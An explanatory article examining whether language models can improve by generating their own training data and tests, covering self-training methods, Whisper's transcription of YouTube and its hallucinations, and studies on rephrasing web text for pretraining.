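# Can AI models improve by generating their own training data and tests?

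## What does it mean for a model to improve itself?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Language models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. To build a model, a developer needs text for it to learn from and tests to measure what it has learned. People used to supply nearly all of both, but models now supply a large part. Developers and commentators often describe this as AI that improves itself.

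"Self-improvement" covers practices with little in common. A model may transcribe a video, rewrite a web page, work through problems with known answers, invent new problems, grade its own work or write tests for later models. In some of these cases the model passes on information from people or the world, while in others it draws only on its earlier training. Whether improvement can continue depends largely on that difference. Understanding it requires some knowledge of how training works.

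### How developers train a language model

Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) uses the rule of thumb that a token is on average about 0.8 of an English word. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. It does this by reducing the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. With natural logarithms, −log *p* is 0.69 when *p* is one half and 4.6 when *p* is one hundredth. The formula doesn't depend on whether the text is true or who wrote it, so a page written by another model trains the model in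 the same way as a page written by a person.

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the score reflects which outputs people prefer in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and whether the output is correct in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use for mathematics and code.

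Most leading companies don't publish the details of these stages, but *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents them for a family of six models from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has about 375 billion weights and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. The team's pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data (text written by models) for pretraining. The model then trained on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including records of agents at work. Next, the team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist copies, for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. Each copy acted in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team then merged the copies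 into one model and fine-tuned it on demonstrations.

Anyone who writes the tests also influences what the model learns, because tests guided this process well before the end. The K2 Team chose its mixture of pretraining data by predicting which mixture would score best on benchmarks, which are standard tests given to many models. The verifier's scores then guided the reinforcement learning, and the last round of fine-tuning targeted weaknesses found by evaluating the merged model.

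### Why developers want model-made data

One reason to have models generate their own training data is that the supply of human-written text is limited. Villalobos and colleagues, most of them at the research group Epoch AI, estimated in June 2024 that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens (90% confidence interval: 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). The estimate counts only text good enough to train on and allows for training on it several times. They forecast with 80% confidence that developers would be using all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032.

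Current training runs use a substantial fraction of that stock, but not all of it. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) lists about 15.6 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and about 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B, which is roughly an eighth of the central estimate. Such totals can overstate how much human text a run used, because some corpora, such as K2-Horizon's, are partly synthetic. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues judged that synthetic data had reliably helped only in fairly narrow domains such as mathematics and coding, but they still named it as one of three plausible ways past the limit. The other two were learning from other kinds of data, such as images and video, and learning more from each token.

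Expert labour is the other expense. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, a firm that supplies such experts, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% of that came from developers of AI models, and the firm pays around two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026) reports the Mercor figures in Chinese, from a financial document obtained by the news site The Information. These costs explain why a developer would like a model to do this work. Mercor's growth also shows that developers were buying far more human judgement in 2026 than the year before, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models have taken over their own training.

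The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason besides price. Once a model matches or exceeds people at some task, human feedback may no longer contain enough information to improve it further.

### The claim as people make it in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an ambitious form of self-improvement, in which a system designs its own successor. Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI and that this trend, taken far enough, leads to such a system, though "we are not there yet". In *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, Pickering (2026) agrees that models generate training data and test cases but calls this "assisted optimization", because people still choose the objectives and validate the data from outside the model.

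These two positions differ less about present practice than about what to call it and where it leads. Anthropic itself reports that people still choose the goals. Inconsistent terminology adds to the disagreement. Strictly, recursive self-improvement means improvement that also makes a system better at producing its next improvement. Kaitlyn Huamani and Barbara Ortutay found in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, that some leading companies apply the term to any feedback from AI into model development, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process. The broad usage covers a long-standing practice. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told them that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

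### Where the new information comes from

It is more useful to sort the practices by what each one gives the model that it did not already have. The table uses the example of a developer who wants a model to get better at algebra.

| Practice | What happens | What comes from outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | A model transcribes recorded algebra lectures, and the developer trains on the transcripts | The content of the lectures |
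| Distillation | A stronger model writes worked solutions, and a weaker model trains on them | Whatever the stronger model knows and the weaker one does not |
| Checked self-training | The model attempts textbook problems, and a program keeps the attempts that reach the printed answer | The problems and the answers |
| Self-set problems | The model also writes the equations, and algebra software decides whether its solutions hold | The software's verdicts |
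| Self-marking | The model writes equations, solves each many times and treats its most common answer as correct | Nothing new |

In conversion, the model works as an instrument, like a scanner. The lecture transcript is a pseudo-label, an answer that a model supplies and training treats as correct, so the model's transcription errors enter the training data along with the lecturer's knowledge.

Distillation involves two models, a teacher that writes the data and a student that trains on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions highly capable models that researchers fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model. The report also notes that distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot directly improve the best models. A student's gains are therefore weak evidence that the strongest model could improve by training on data it generates itself.

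In checked self-training, the model writes all of its new training data, and the only outside contribution is a verdict from a checker, which may be an answer key, a program run or a proof checker. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information per attempt, but that bit can matter a great deal because it separates the attempts worth imitating from the rest. STaR, an early method of this kind that the field has built on since 2022, fine-tunes a model on its own lines of reasoning that end in the right answer.

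When the model also writes the problems, existing answer keys don't cover them, so the checker has to judge answers to new questions. Software can do this for equations and computer programs, but it is much harder to say what could do it for a legal opinion. Self-marking removes the separate checker. In Self-Alignment Optimization, for example, the model role-plays different people to invent requests, answers them, evaluates the answers and trains on its own preferences among them. This kind of marking will not catch an error that the model makes consistently.

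Real systems do not always fit a single row. Some methods take problems from outside but settle the answers by a majority vote of the model's own responses, so the model marks its own work without setting the problems. A single training run can also combine several practices. K2-Horizon's pretraining data include rewritten text, and its reinforcement learning relies on verifiers. Two of the smaller models tended to get stuck repeating themselves, so the K2 Team built corrective training examples from their looping outputs. The categories therefore describe steps in training, and calling a whole model "self-trained" gives little information about how it was trained.

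### A looser definition

Yang and colleagues define self-improvement as learning in which a model repeatedly raises its own capabilities "without continuous human-in-the-loop supervision". The definition requires autonomy, meaning that nobody annotates data or corrects outputs by hand once the loop is running. It also requires continuity, meaning that each round uses the results of earlier ones to produce better training signals. They explicitly allow outside components, including teacher models, verifiers and automated evaluators.

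A script could test a small model every week, have a much stronger model write lessons on whatever the small one got wrong, and retrain it. The script needs no human and each round builds on the last, so it meets both conditions of the survey's definition, even though everything the small model gains comes from its teacher, the stronger model. Self-marking is a much narrower idea, because it allows neither a teacher nor a verifier. But the survey's definition is stricter in requiring continuity, which excludes a model that marks its own answers once, trains on them and stops.

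The survey also sorts the ways a model can acquire data, and these labels need care too. In curation, a model selects from existing text. Craw4LLM, for example, chose which web pages to download and reached over 95% of the best achievable pretraining performance after visiting 21% of the addresses. In environment interaction, a model searches the web, runs code or plays a game and records what happens. Synthetic generation is the survey's most autonomous category. Yang and colleagues describe it as the model detaching from external environments and producing new data from its own resources. But their examples include TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that other researchers used to train models with fewer than ten million weights. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those stories, so the data came from outside the models being trained.

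### Five questions to ask of a result

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *Phantom Gains* why such details determine what a result means. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-8B, on mathematics for three rounds of 256 problems each. One copy learned from a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. Others learned from their own answers, filtered in one case to those that matched the known solution and in another to those that agreed with a majority vote. An untrained copy took the same tests as a control.

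1. Was the generator stronger than the student? Xu and colleagues identified 22 competition problems that the original model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. The stronger teacher produced improvement on 8 to 11 of them, and three forms of self-training on 0 to 2. On the ten problems that the original model never solved, the comparison was inconclusive. This is one small model in one subject, but an experiment that mixed the two sources of data would have hidden the difference entirely.

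2. What came from outside? The answer key is easy to overlook because it adds no text to the training data. So are the problems themselves. Even the copy that learned from majority votes worked on problems that people had collected.

3. Was compute matched? A method that generates eight answers and keeps one has spent computing power on all eight, and the fair comparison is with a rival that had the same budget to spend in some other way. Xu and colleagues matched the problems, the number of examples kept and the evaluation. That goes further than a plain before-and-after score, though it leaves open what each example cost to produce.

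4. Was the test held out? A held-out test is one whose questions played no part in training or in choosing the training data. Researchers normally apply one well-known majority-vote method, TTRL, directly to the questions of the target test, without their answers, so its score is not held out in this sense. Neither is a benchmark that a developer has used to pick a data mixture. Noise can mislead even on a clean test. When Xu and colleagues evaluated the untrained model twice, with 128 attempts per problem, it solved 7 of the 25 problems that it had failed completely the first time. A common measure of self-improvement would have counted all seven as new abilities.

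5. How many rounds did the researchers run? A single round may only make a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally, and that kind of gain can run out. Losses may also build up behind a rising average. On 1,163 problems near the edge of the model's ability, Xu and colleagues counted 88 to 106 that it had solved before training and failed after three rounds, where noise alone would account for about 8.

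## Is transcribing video a way for a model to make its own training data?

Much recorded speech has no written version, so transcribing it gives developers training text that no web page contains. Speech-recognition models have made this cheap. Usually the speakers supply the new information and the model only converts it to text, although people often describe this as AI making its own training data. The exception is a speech-recognition model that learns from its predecessor's transcripts. OpenAI's Whisper, the tool in the best-known case, has been used in both ways.

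### The report about YouTube and GPT-4

The best-known case rests on unnamed sources. In April 2024, Cade Metz and colleagues reported in The New York Times (republished by the NZ Herald) that OpenAI had run out of reputable English text on the internet while developing its latest system. They wrote that OpenAI researchers created Whisper to get more text, and that a team transcribed over one million hours of YouTube videos and used the transcripts to train GPT-4. Two sources said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped collect the videos. Five people with knowledge of Google's practices said that Google had also transcribed YouTube videos for its models.

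OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied this. It told the Times that each of its models has "a unique data set that we curate", and, according to IBTimes India, it told The Verge that it uses "numerous sources including publicly available data and partnerships for non-public data". According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Google reportedly used transcriptions of YouTube videos*, a Google spokesperson said the company was unaware of any such use by OpenAI. According to Fortune's (2024) summary, the Times had reported that some Google employees knew, and that Google kept quiet to avoid drawing attention to its own use of the videos. Google said its models train on some YouTube content, under agreements with creators.

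The million hours and the link to GPT-4 therefore depend on the newspaper's sources, and the newspaper was suing OpenAI over training data at the time. OpenAI's motive for building Whisper is harder to establish. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, gives the goal as a speech recogniser that works reliably without tuning for each new kind of recording. OpenAI released the models for anyone to use, but it could have wanted both a reliable recogniser and a source of training text.

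It is still disputed whether such use is allowed. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said in an interview covered by Fortune (2024) that downloading videos or transcripts would break the site's terms. In late 2026 federal judges let creators' suits over scraped YouTube videos go ahead against Runway (Law360, *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*) and Apple (MediaPost, *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping*, 2026), but neither case involves OpenAI.

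### How Whisper turns sound into text

Whisper works on 30 seconds of audio at a time. The software first converts the sound to 16,000 measurements per second. Every 10 milliseconds, it records how much energy a 25-millisecond window of the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands. The result is a spectrogram, a picture-like grid 3,000 columns wide and 80 rows high.

A neural network called the encoder turns this grid into a more abstract description of the audio. A second network, the decoder, then writes the transcript one token at a time. It begins with a few control tokens that indicate the language (or that there is no speech), whether to transcribe or translate into English, and whether to include time stamps. It then writes the words, followed by a token that marks the end of the segment.

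Radford and colleagues describe the decoder as an "audio-conditional language model". Unlike an ordinary language model, it predicts each token from the audio as well as the preceding text. It needs the text to choose between words that sound the same, such as "their" and "there". But it has to produce a likely continuation even when the audio doesn't contain enough information. Early versions of Whisper wrote plausible but almost always incorrect names for speakers, because many of their training transcripts included speakers' names. Radford and colleagues fixed this by briefly fine-tuning the models on transcripts without those names.

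Most of the information in a Whisper transcript therefore comes from the recording, and a small amount comes from Whisper. Asking a model to rewrite a web page is different because the developer could already train on the original text.

### How much text a million hours gives

OpenAI has published no token count for its transcripts, but other projects allow an estimate. For *PodGPT*, Jia, Bit and colleagues (2024) transcribed about 3,700 hours of science and medicine podcasts into about 42 million tokens, or roughly 11,350 tokens an hour. At 0.8 words per token, that is about 150 words a minute, an ordinary speaking pace. At the same rate, a million hours would give about 11 billion tokens, or 9 billion words.

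A much larger collection yielded nearly the same number of tokens per hour. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of openly licensed text that includes transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos, or over 470,000 hours. After filtering, the transcripts came to 4.7 billion tokens, about 10,000 per hour of video.

The Times put the largest training sets of leading chatbots at about three trillion words. The transcripts' nine billion words are 0.3% of that, or about 1.8% if the model trains on them six times. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4's training set, so the true share could be higher or lower. A developer would need about 330 million hours of speech to reach three trillion words from speech alone.

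A million hours of video therefore did little to relieve a shortage of text, if that was the reason for transcribing it. The transcripts may have been more useful for the kind of language they contained than for their quantity. People explain things differently aloud, and written text contains relatively little natural conversation.

Developers without OpenAI's resources can now download transcripts. Makaryan's *Transcribing YouTube Videos for LLM Training* describes YouTube-Commons, a dataset released by the French company Pleias with transcripts of over two million videos and nearly 30 billion words. That averages 15,000 words a video, or about 100 minutes of continuous talk, compared with about 26 minutes a video in the Common Pile, so the total may count some speech more than once, for instance in translation. Kandpal and colleagues left YouTube-Commons out of the Common Pile because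 they weren't confident that the copyright holders had supplied its licences. Instead, they chose more than 2,000 channels by hand and transcribed the videos again.

### What transcripts do for the model that learns from them

PodGPT is the most direct public test. Jia and colleagues took three existing language models, with 2 to 8 billion weights, and continued pretraining them on the podcast transcripts for five passes. The resulting models scored an average of 3.51 percentage points higher than the originals on multiple-choice questions in science, mathematics and medicine. *npj Biomedical Innovations* published the study in 2025 (Smillie, 2025, *New AI Model PodGPT Blends Research and Podcasts for Smarter Health Answers*).

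Some of the individual results are hard to explain as knowledge the models learned from the podcasts. The podcasts all featured doctors and scientists talking in English, yet the Llama model with 8 billion weights improved by 19.99 points on chemistry questions and 11.53 points on mathematics questions, both in Chinese. The extra training may instead have made the model better at answering in the expected multiple-choice format. Telling these explanations apart would require a control model trained on the same amount of written text, but the published comparison is with the original models, before the extra training.

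For two other reasons, PodGPT is a limited guide for a developer who wants to transcribe YouTube. Jia and colleagues chose podcasts by scientific journals and qualified experts, and people reviewed all the transcripts by hand, which nobody could do for a million hours of video. Jia and colleagues also report that podcast training did not help on a few benchmarks, which they attribute to the difference between conversation and what those benchmarks test.

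The Common Pile looks like a better guide, because the team used it to pretrain language models from scratch. One of them, Comma v0.1-1T, has 7 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens. It beat earlier models with similar budgets on more than half of the benchmarks. But video transcripts made up only 0.47% of its training mixture. The team trained the model on them once, but on most of the scientific papers, encyclopedia pages and forum discussions six times. The team also left the transcripts out of the final "cool-down" phase, which used about 37.5 billion tokens from sources it considered high-quality.

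The evidence behind that weighting is too thin to support a judgment on transcribed speech. To set the weights, Kandpal and colleagues trained small models on single sources and favoured the sources whose models scored well. According to the main text, they tested only sources big enough to need fewer than four repetitions in a run of 28 billion tokens. At 4.7 billion tokens, the video transcripts would have needed six. In the appendix they describe testing every source, but they give no scores. Medical papers from the PubMed archive also got a single pass and no place in the cool-down, so this treatment was not unique to speech.

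They did measure the effect of removing one other source, a collection of question-answering and similar task data that made up 0.51% of the mixture. Without it, a small model's average score fell from 40.8 to 40.0, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, fell from 39.9 to 37.6. So half a percent of the data can visibly affect scores when it resembles the test. Running the same experiment on the video transcripts would be straightforward and would reveal more about the value of YouTube speech than the overall scores do.

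*On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* (Vong and Lake, 2026) examines how much accuracy a model loses when it learns from automatic transcripts instead of human ones. The data came from cameras that three young children wore on their heads. The model learns to match words with video frames, and the test gives it a word and four pictures to choose from, so guessing scores 25%. An earlier version trained on human transcripts of one child's videos scored 61.6%, compared with 56.9% when the model was trained on Whisper's automatic transcripts of the same videos.

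The gap of 4.7 points between these results isn't trivial, although Vong and Lake call them comparable. It may not cleanly measure transcript quality, because they also replaced the part of the model that processes images. The test is also forgiving, because it covers 22 common objects and places whose names come up so often that a model can do well even if it misses some mentions. Whisper did provide more data. When Vong and Lake trained on all of that child's videos, about 3.5 times as much data, accuracy rose to 63.2%, slightly above the result with human transcripts.

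No public experiment isolates the effect of transcripts on GPT-4. That would require training a second GPT-4 in the same way but without them. The available studies make it plausible that the transcripts helped, but they don't let us estimate how much.

### Text that nobody spoke

Automatic transcripts contain misheard words, as human ones do. Whisper can also write fluent sentences where the audio contains no speech. A typical example is "thank you for watching" over a stretch of music. This happens because the decoder has learned to continue text, and it may do so even when there is nothing to transcribe.

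In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) measured how often this happens with large-v3, the version of Whisper that PodGPT used. The model wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of silence with background noise, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. If a stray full stop also counts as an error, the rate was 100% in all three groups.

Some other measurements from 2026 are lower, partly because they allow for filtering. Whisper estimates the probability that a segment contains no speech, and the surrounding software can discard the text when that estimate is high. With the default threshold, *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) still found text on 44.25% of clips from one collection of environmental sounds and 76.08% of clips from a collection of city noises. For the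 same collection of city noises, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports 95.2%, using a rule with two thresholds. A hallucination rate for Whisper is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the type of audio and the filter.

These figures describe audio that has no correct transcript, so they don't mean that half of a typical transcript is false. The problem is much rarer in recordings of people talking. Koenecke and colleagues, whose 2024 study Zolkepli cites, ran more than 13,000 speech clips through Whisper and found wholly invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcripts. The recordings came from research on aphasia, a language disorder, and the rate was higher for speakers who paused longer.

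The quality of YouTube transcripts depends heavily on how the audio was cut. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips on which a speech model either repeated itself at length or wrote words where a separate detector found no voice. This happened on 0.41% of clips in GigaSpeech, which consists of podcasts and YouTube videos already cut down to the speech. The rate was 54.70% in AudioSet, which also comes from YouTube but keeps the background noise and music. A developer who transcribes whole videos gets audio like AudioSet's. Running a voice detector first prevents many of these failures but may lose some quiet speech.

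The invented text probably does little harm in the pretraining of a language model, because there is so little of it. A million hours contains 120 million segments of 30 seconds. If 1% of them contained an invented sentence of 15 tokens, that would add up to 18 million tokens, under 0.2% of the total. But Whisper tends to invent the same phrases repeatedly, so some of them would appear very often in the training data. A developer can search for those phrases and delete them, though invented sentences that fit their surroundings are harder to find.

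The consequences are worse when the student is another speech recogniser. Several developers have trained such models on Whisper's transcripts, including Distil-Whisper, a smaller version that takes less computing power to run. They usually filter out the transcripts that look wrong. Zolkepli argues that this hides the fault without fixing it. The student is trained only on cases in which Whisper was right, and none of these pairs music with an empty transcript, so the student has no examples from which to learn when to output nothing.

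Adding such examples helps, but it can also make a model miss real speech. One Malay version of Whisper, whose developers had added non-speech audio, wrote words on only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it recovered only 41.1% of the phrases people actually spoke in the recordings, against 69.8% for the base model. To address this, Zolkepli collected 40,891 phrases that Whisper tends to invent, in 100 languages, and generated recordings of them with text-to-speech. Training on these recordings together with non-speech audio cut the error on silence from 61.9% to 2.4% in the best version and raised the recovery of spoken phrases to 82.7%. That version still wrote words on 47.8% of real recordings without a voice.

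This remedy also uses model-made data, but the correct transcript was known before the recording existed. A pseudo-label, by contrast, is a model's guess at the text of an existing recording. If the speech generator mispronounces a phrase here, the label is still the intended text.

### When Whisper learned from Whisper

In 2022 OpenAI tried to keep machine-made transcripts out of Whisper's training data. It trained the first version on 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts online. Many of those transcripts came from older speech-recognition software, and Radford and colleagues cite research in which training on a mixture of human and machine-made data had significantly impaired translation systems. They looked for signs of machine transcription, such as text all in capitals or without commas, and removed transcripts that had them. They then trained an initial model, inspected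 by hand the large sources it did badly on, and found machine-made captions that the automatic rules had missed. Radford and colleagues present the fact that their approach needed no self-training as a strength.

OpenAI had removed machine-made transcripts from its earlier training data, but they made up four-fifths of the data for large-v3, released in 2023. According to the model card, Hugging Face's *Whisper*, OpenAI trained large-v3 on 1 million hours of "weakly labeled" audio, meaning audio with existing transcripts of uneven quality, and 4 million hours transcribed by the previous version, large-v2. The card gives no reason for the change. The older machine-made captions came from a variety of weaker systems, many of which left out punctuation, so OpenAI may have judged that large-v2 was good enough to learn from.

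This is self-training, since large-v2 is large-v3's direct predecessor and both turn sound into text. For 4 million hours of audio, large-v3's only guide to the correct text was large-v2's output. GPT-4's reported use of transcripts is different because GPT-4 was learning language and facts from what people had said, not learning to transcribe. If typists had made the transcripts instead, GPT-4's training text would have been nearly the same, but what large-v3 was learning would have changed.

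Large-v3 also learned from the audio itself. The 4 million hours were real recordings, with voices, accents and microphones that large-v2's labels could not have supplied. Training on real audio is one way a model can become more accurate than the model that labelled it. If large-v2 gets a word wrong in one noisy recording out of ten, large-v3 still has nine correct examples and can learn the correct pattern. But if large-v2 misspells a surname every time, all ten examples are wrong and large-v3 will probably copy the error.

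The model card reports 10 to 20% fewer errors than large-v2 across a wide variety of languages. Zolkepli tested both versions, and the results broadly agree with that figure.

| Test | large-v2 | large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Word errors, English audiobooks | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Word errors, Malaysian speech | 35.4% | 31.8% |
| Word errors, speech in background noise | 41.6% | 34.5% |
| Character errors, typical language of 58 | 9.7% | 7.5% |
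| Clips with invented words, silence | 85.7% | 61.9% |
| Clips with invented words, music | 98.7% | 97.0% |
| Clips with invented words, other sounds | 98.8% | 89.9% |

Errors on speech fell by 10% to 23%. Invented text became less common over silence but stayed about as common over music. At least on these tests, a round of self-training did not increase invented text, but most of it remained.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the self-training, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Large-v3 uses a finer spectrogram, with 128 frequency bands instead of 80. The audio with existing transcripts, which did not rely on large-v2's labels, grew from 680,000 hours to a million. Large-v3 also processed more audio during training, making two passes over 5 million hours for a total of 10 million, compared with 3.4 to 5.1 million for large-v2, which made roughly five to seven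 and a half passes over the original data.

A fair test would train the same network for the same length of time on the million weakly labelled hours alone, and measure how far it fell short of large-v3. The model card contains no such comparison. It also describes only one round, in which large-v2 labelled data for large-v3. That doesn't show whether the process could be repeated with each new model, since errors that survive one round become training data for the next.

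## Does rewriting existing text produce better training data?

Unlike transcription, rephrasing starts from pages the developer already has. A model restates each page in another form, and the developer trains a new model on both the restatements and the originals. In most published experiments, this works better than the same amount of training on the originals alone, and even a small model can do the rewriting. But a more capable rewriter barely improves the result, which makes it harder to compound the gains by repeating the process.

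### From web page to training text

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) introduced rewriting as a way to produce pretraining data in *Rephrasing the Web*. They took passages from C4, a public collection of scraped web pages, and limited them to 300 tokens because longer passages often lost information when rewritten. They asked Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, to paraphrase each passage in Wikipedia-style English. Other prompts asked for language a toddler could follow, for terse and difficult prose, or for questions and answers. A rambling post about a dripping tap might become a short entry on tap washers, or a question and answer about why taps drip. The team then pretrained new models on equal parts rewrites and original pages.

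"Rephrasing the Web" describes language models trained on a mix of original web pages and AI-written rewrites of them. The mix included the originals because real users make typos, and a model needs some practice with untidy text. Models trained on rewrites alone were much worse at predicting several kinds of real writing, including old books and philosophy papers.

A model with 1.3 billion weights averaged 49.4% on eight general tests after training on 85 billion tokens of web text plus question-and-answer rewrites. A model trained on twice as much web text and no rewrites averaged 47.3%. Maini and colleagues estimate that rewriting makes pretraining about three times faster. That estimate leaves out the computing used for rewriting, which was more than pretraining a model of this size took. They expected the extra computing to be worthwhile for larger models, and one set of rewrites can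 also be reused in many training runs.

*RePro* (2025) trained a small model specifically to rephrase text, and counted the computing used for both rephrasing and pretraining. It gave the same total to a comparison model that learned only from real text. That model went four times through the best 28.8 billion tokens from a pool of 72 billion. The model trained with rewrites still did better in all five categories of test.

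Maini and colleagues conclude that rewrites speed up learning but cannot supply new knowledge, though one of their results complicates this. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, a model trained only on rewrites scored 44.0%, compared with about 34% for one trained on web text. They suspect that Mistral-7B corrected some misconceptions while rewriting the pages. If so, those corrections came from Mistral's earlier training, not from the pages.

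### Why restating a fact helps

Rewriting can help because a model doesn't take in everything on a page it trains on, and it may be unable to use some of what it does take in. But if a model has learned only from a set of pages, its rewrites can't contain more information about the world than those pages did. This follows from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory that says processing data cannot add information about its source.

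Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, demonstrated this with 100,000 invented people. Each had a six-sentence biography giving their date and place of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained small models on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and then tested them on the same kinds of questions about the other half.

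A later part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), gives the clearest figures. A model trained on one biography per person, with the facts always in the same order, answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to over 96.6% when each person had five biographies in different wordings with the sentences shuffled, even though both models had seen every fact.

The first model had memorised the biographies and could complete sentences from them. Allen-Zhu and Li examined where the model stored each fact to see why it failed on questions. They found the facts spread across its internal representations of all the words in a biography. After reading the birthday, home town and university of an invented person, Anya Briar Forger, in the usual order, the model could recall that she studied communications. But a question about her subject includes only her name. Shuffling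 and rewording each biography's sentences makes the surrounding words unreliable as cues, so the model learns to attach the fact to the name.

The rewriter doesn't need to know any of the facts. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, even shuffling sentences or translating them into French helps. When they varied only some people's biographies, the model got better at answering questions about the other people too.

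Adding question-and-answer pairs to the training data can provide some of the same benefit as rewriting. Mixing pairs about half of the people into pretraining raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6% without any rewriting. This may be one reason the question-and-answer format works so well for rewrites.

The web is less uniform than these biographies. Well-known facts already appear there in many different wordings, so rewriting should matter most for facts that appear only once or twice.

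### How large the gains are

The largest headline gain comes from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI team, 2025) describes BeyondWeb, which rewrites web pages in different formats and styles. The team trained a model with 8 billion weights on 180 billion tokens, of which 40% were rewrites and 60% ordinary web text. It averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks, against 56.6% for a model trained on web text alone. It matched the web-only model's final score after 23.2 billion tokens, or 7.7 times sooner.

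Rewriting probably doesn't account for all of that difference. The ordinary web text came from RedPajama, a collection with little filtering, while BeyondWeb started from selected high-quality pages in a different collection. A smaller experiment by the same team is a fairer test because both models used the same source pages. One model with a billion weights was trained twice on 10 billion tokens of good web text and scored 45.5%. Another was trained on that text once, together with rewrites of the same pages, and scored 49.2%.

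The form of the synthetic text mattered in these experiments. Training on page summaries gave 46.7%, while training on model-written continuations of the pages in the same style gave 46.2%, only 0.7 points better than repeating the real text.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). They measured loss, the average −log *p* that pretraining reduces, on text the models had not trained on. With larger amounts of training data, models trained on one-third rewrites and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times sooner than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewrites alone was no faster than training on web text. Models trained only on textbook chapters that a model wrote from an outline, without a source page to restate, did notably worse. The web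 text was unfiltered, so the comparison again somewhat favours rewriting.

Whether rewriting appears to help can depend on the quality of the web text it is compared with. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared a dozen rewriting prompts in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* For each prompt, they trained a model with 1.2 billion weights on 21 billion tokens, half of them rewritten. The pages came from the higher-quality part of FineWeb, a web collection, which on its own gave an average score of 11.82 over 12 benchmarks. Replacing half of the text with Wikipedia-style rewrites raised the score to 13.14, but DCLM, another web collection, gave 13.77 with no rewriting. A developer who used FineWeb would have gained more by switching to DCLM than by rewriting pages in that style.

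More structured formats did beat DCLM. Tutorials scored 14.30, FAQs 14.45, tables with a question attached 14.83, and math word problems with worked solutions 15.31. Rewriting also made poor pages useful. A model trained half on good pages and half on tutorials made from the worst pages scored 12.99, compared with 11.82 for good pages alone.

Some of the improvement may be practice for the test, because tables and questions look more like benchmarks than ordinary web pages do. Niklaus and colleagues distinguish data that is better in general from data that happens to match a benchmark's format. Their table format raised the score on SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension, by 18.72 points over DCLM. But the score on HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense, fell from 9.25 to 7.66.

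### How much to mix in, and what goes wrong

Three of these teams also trained models on rewrites alone, and all three found that mixing rewrites with web text generally works better. Their estimates of the best share of rewrites differ. Kang and colleagues put it at about 30%, which is approximate because they tried no shares between 20% and 50%. Niklaus and colleagues got their best scores with 60% to 80% rewrites, though every share they tried from 10% to 90% beat web text alone.

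Kang and colleagues tested how well a model predicts ordinary text, which should favour more ordinary text in training, while Niklaus and colleagues used question benchmarks, which should favour structured rewrites. The two teams also used different rewriting prompts and web collections, so a developer can't simply copy either number.

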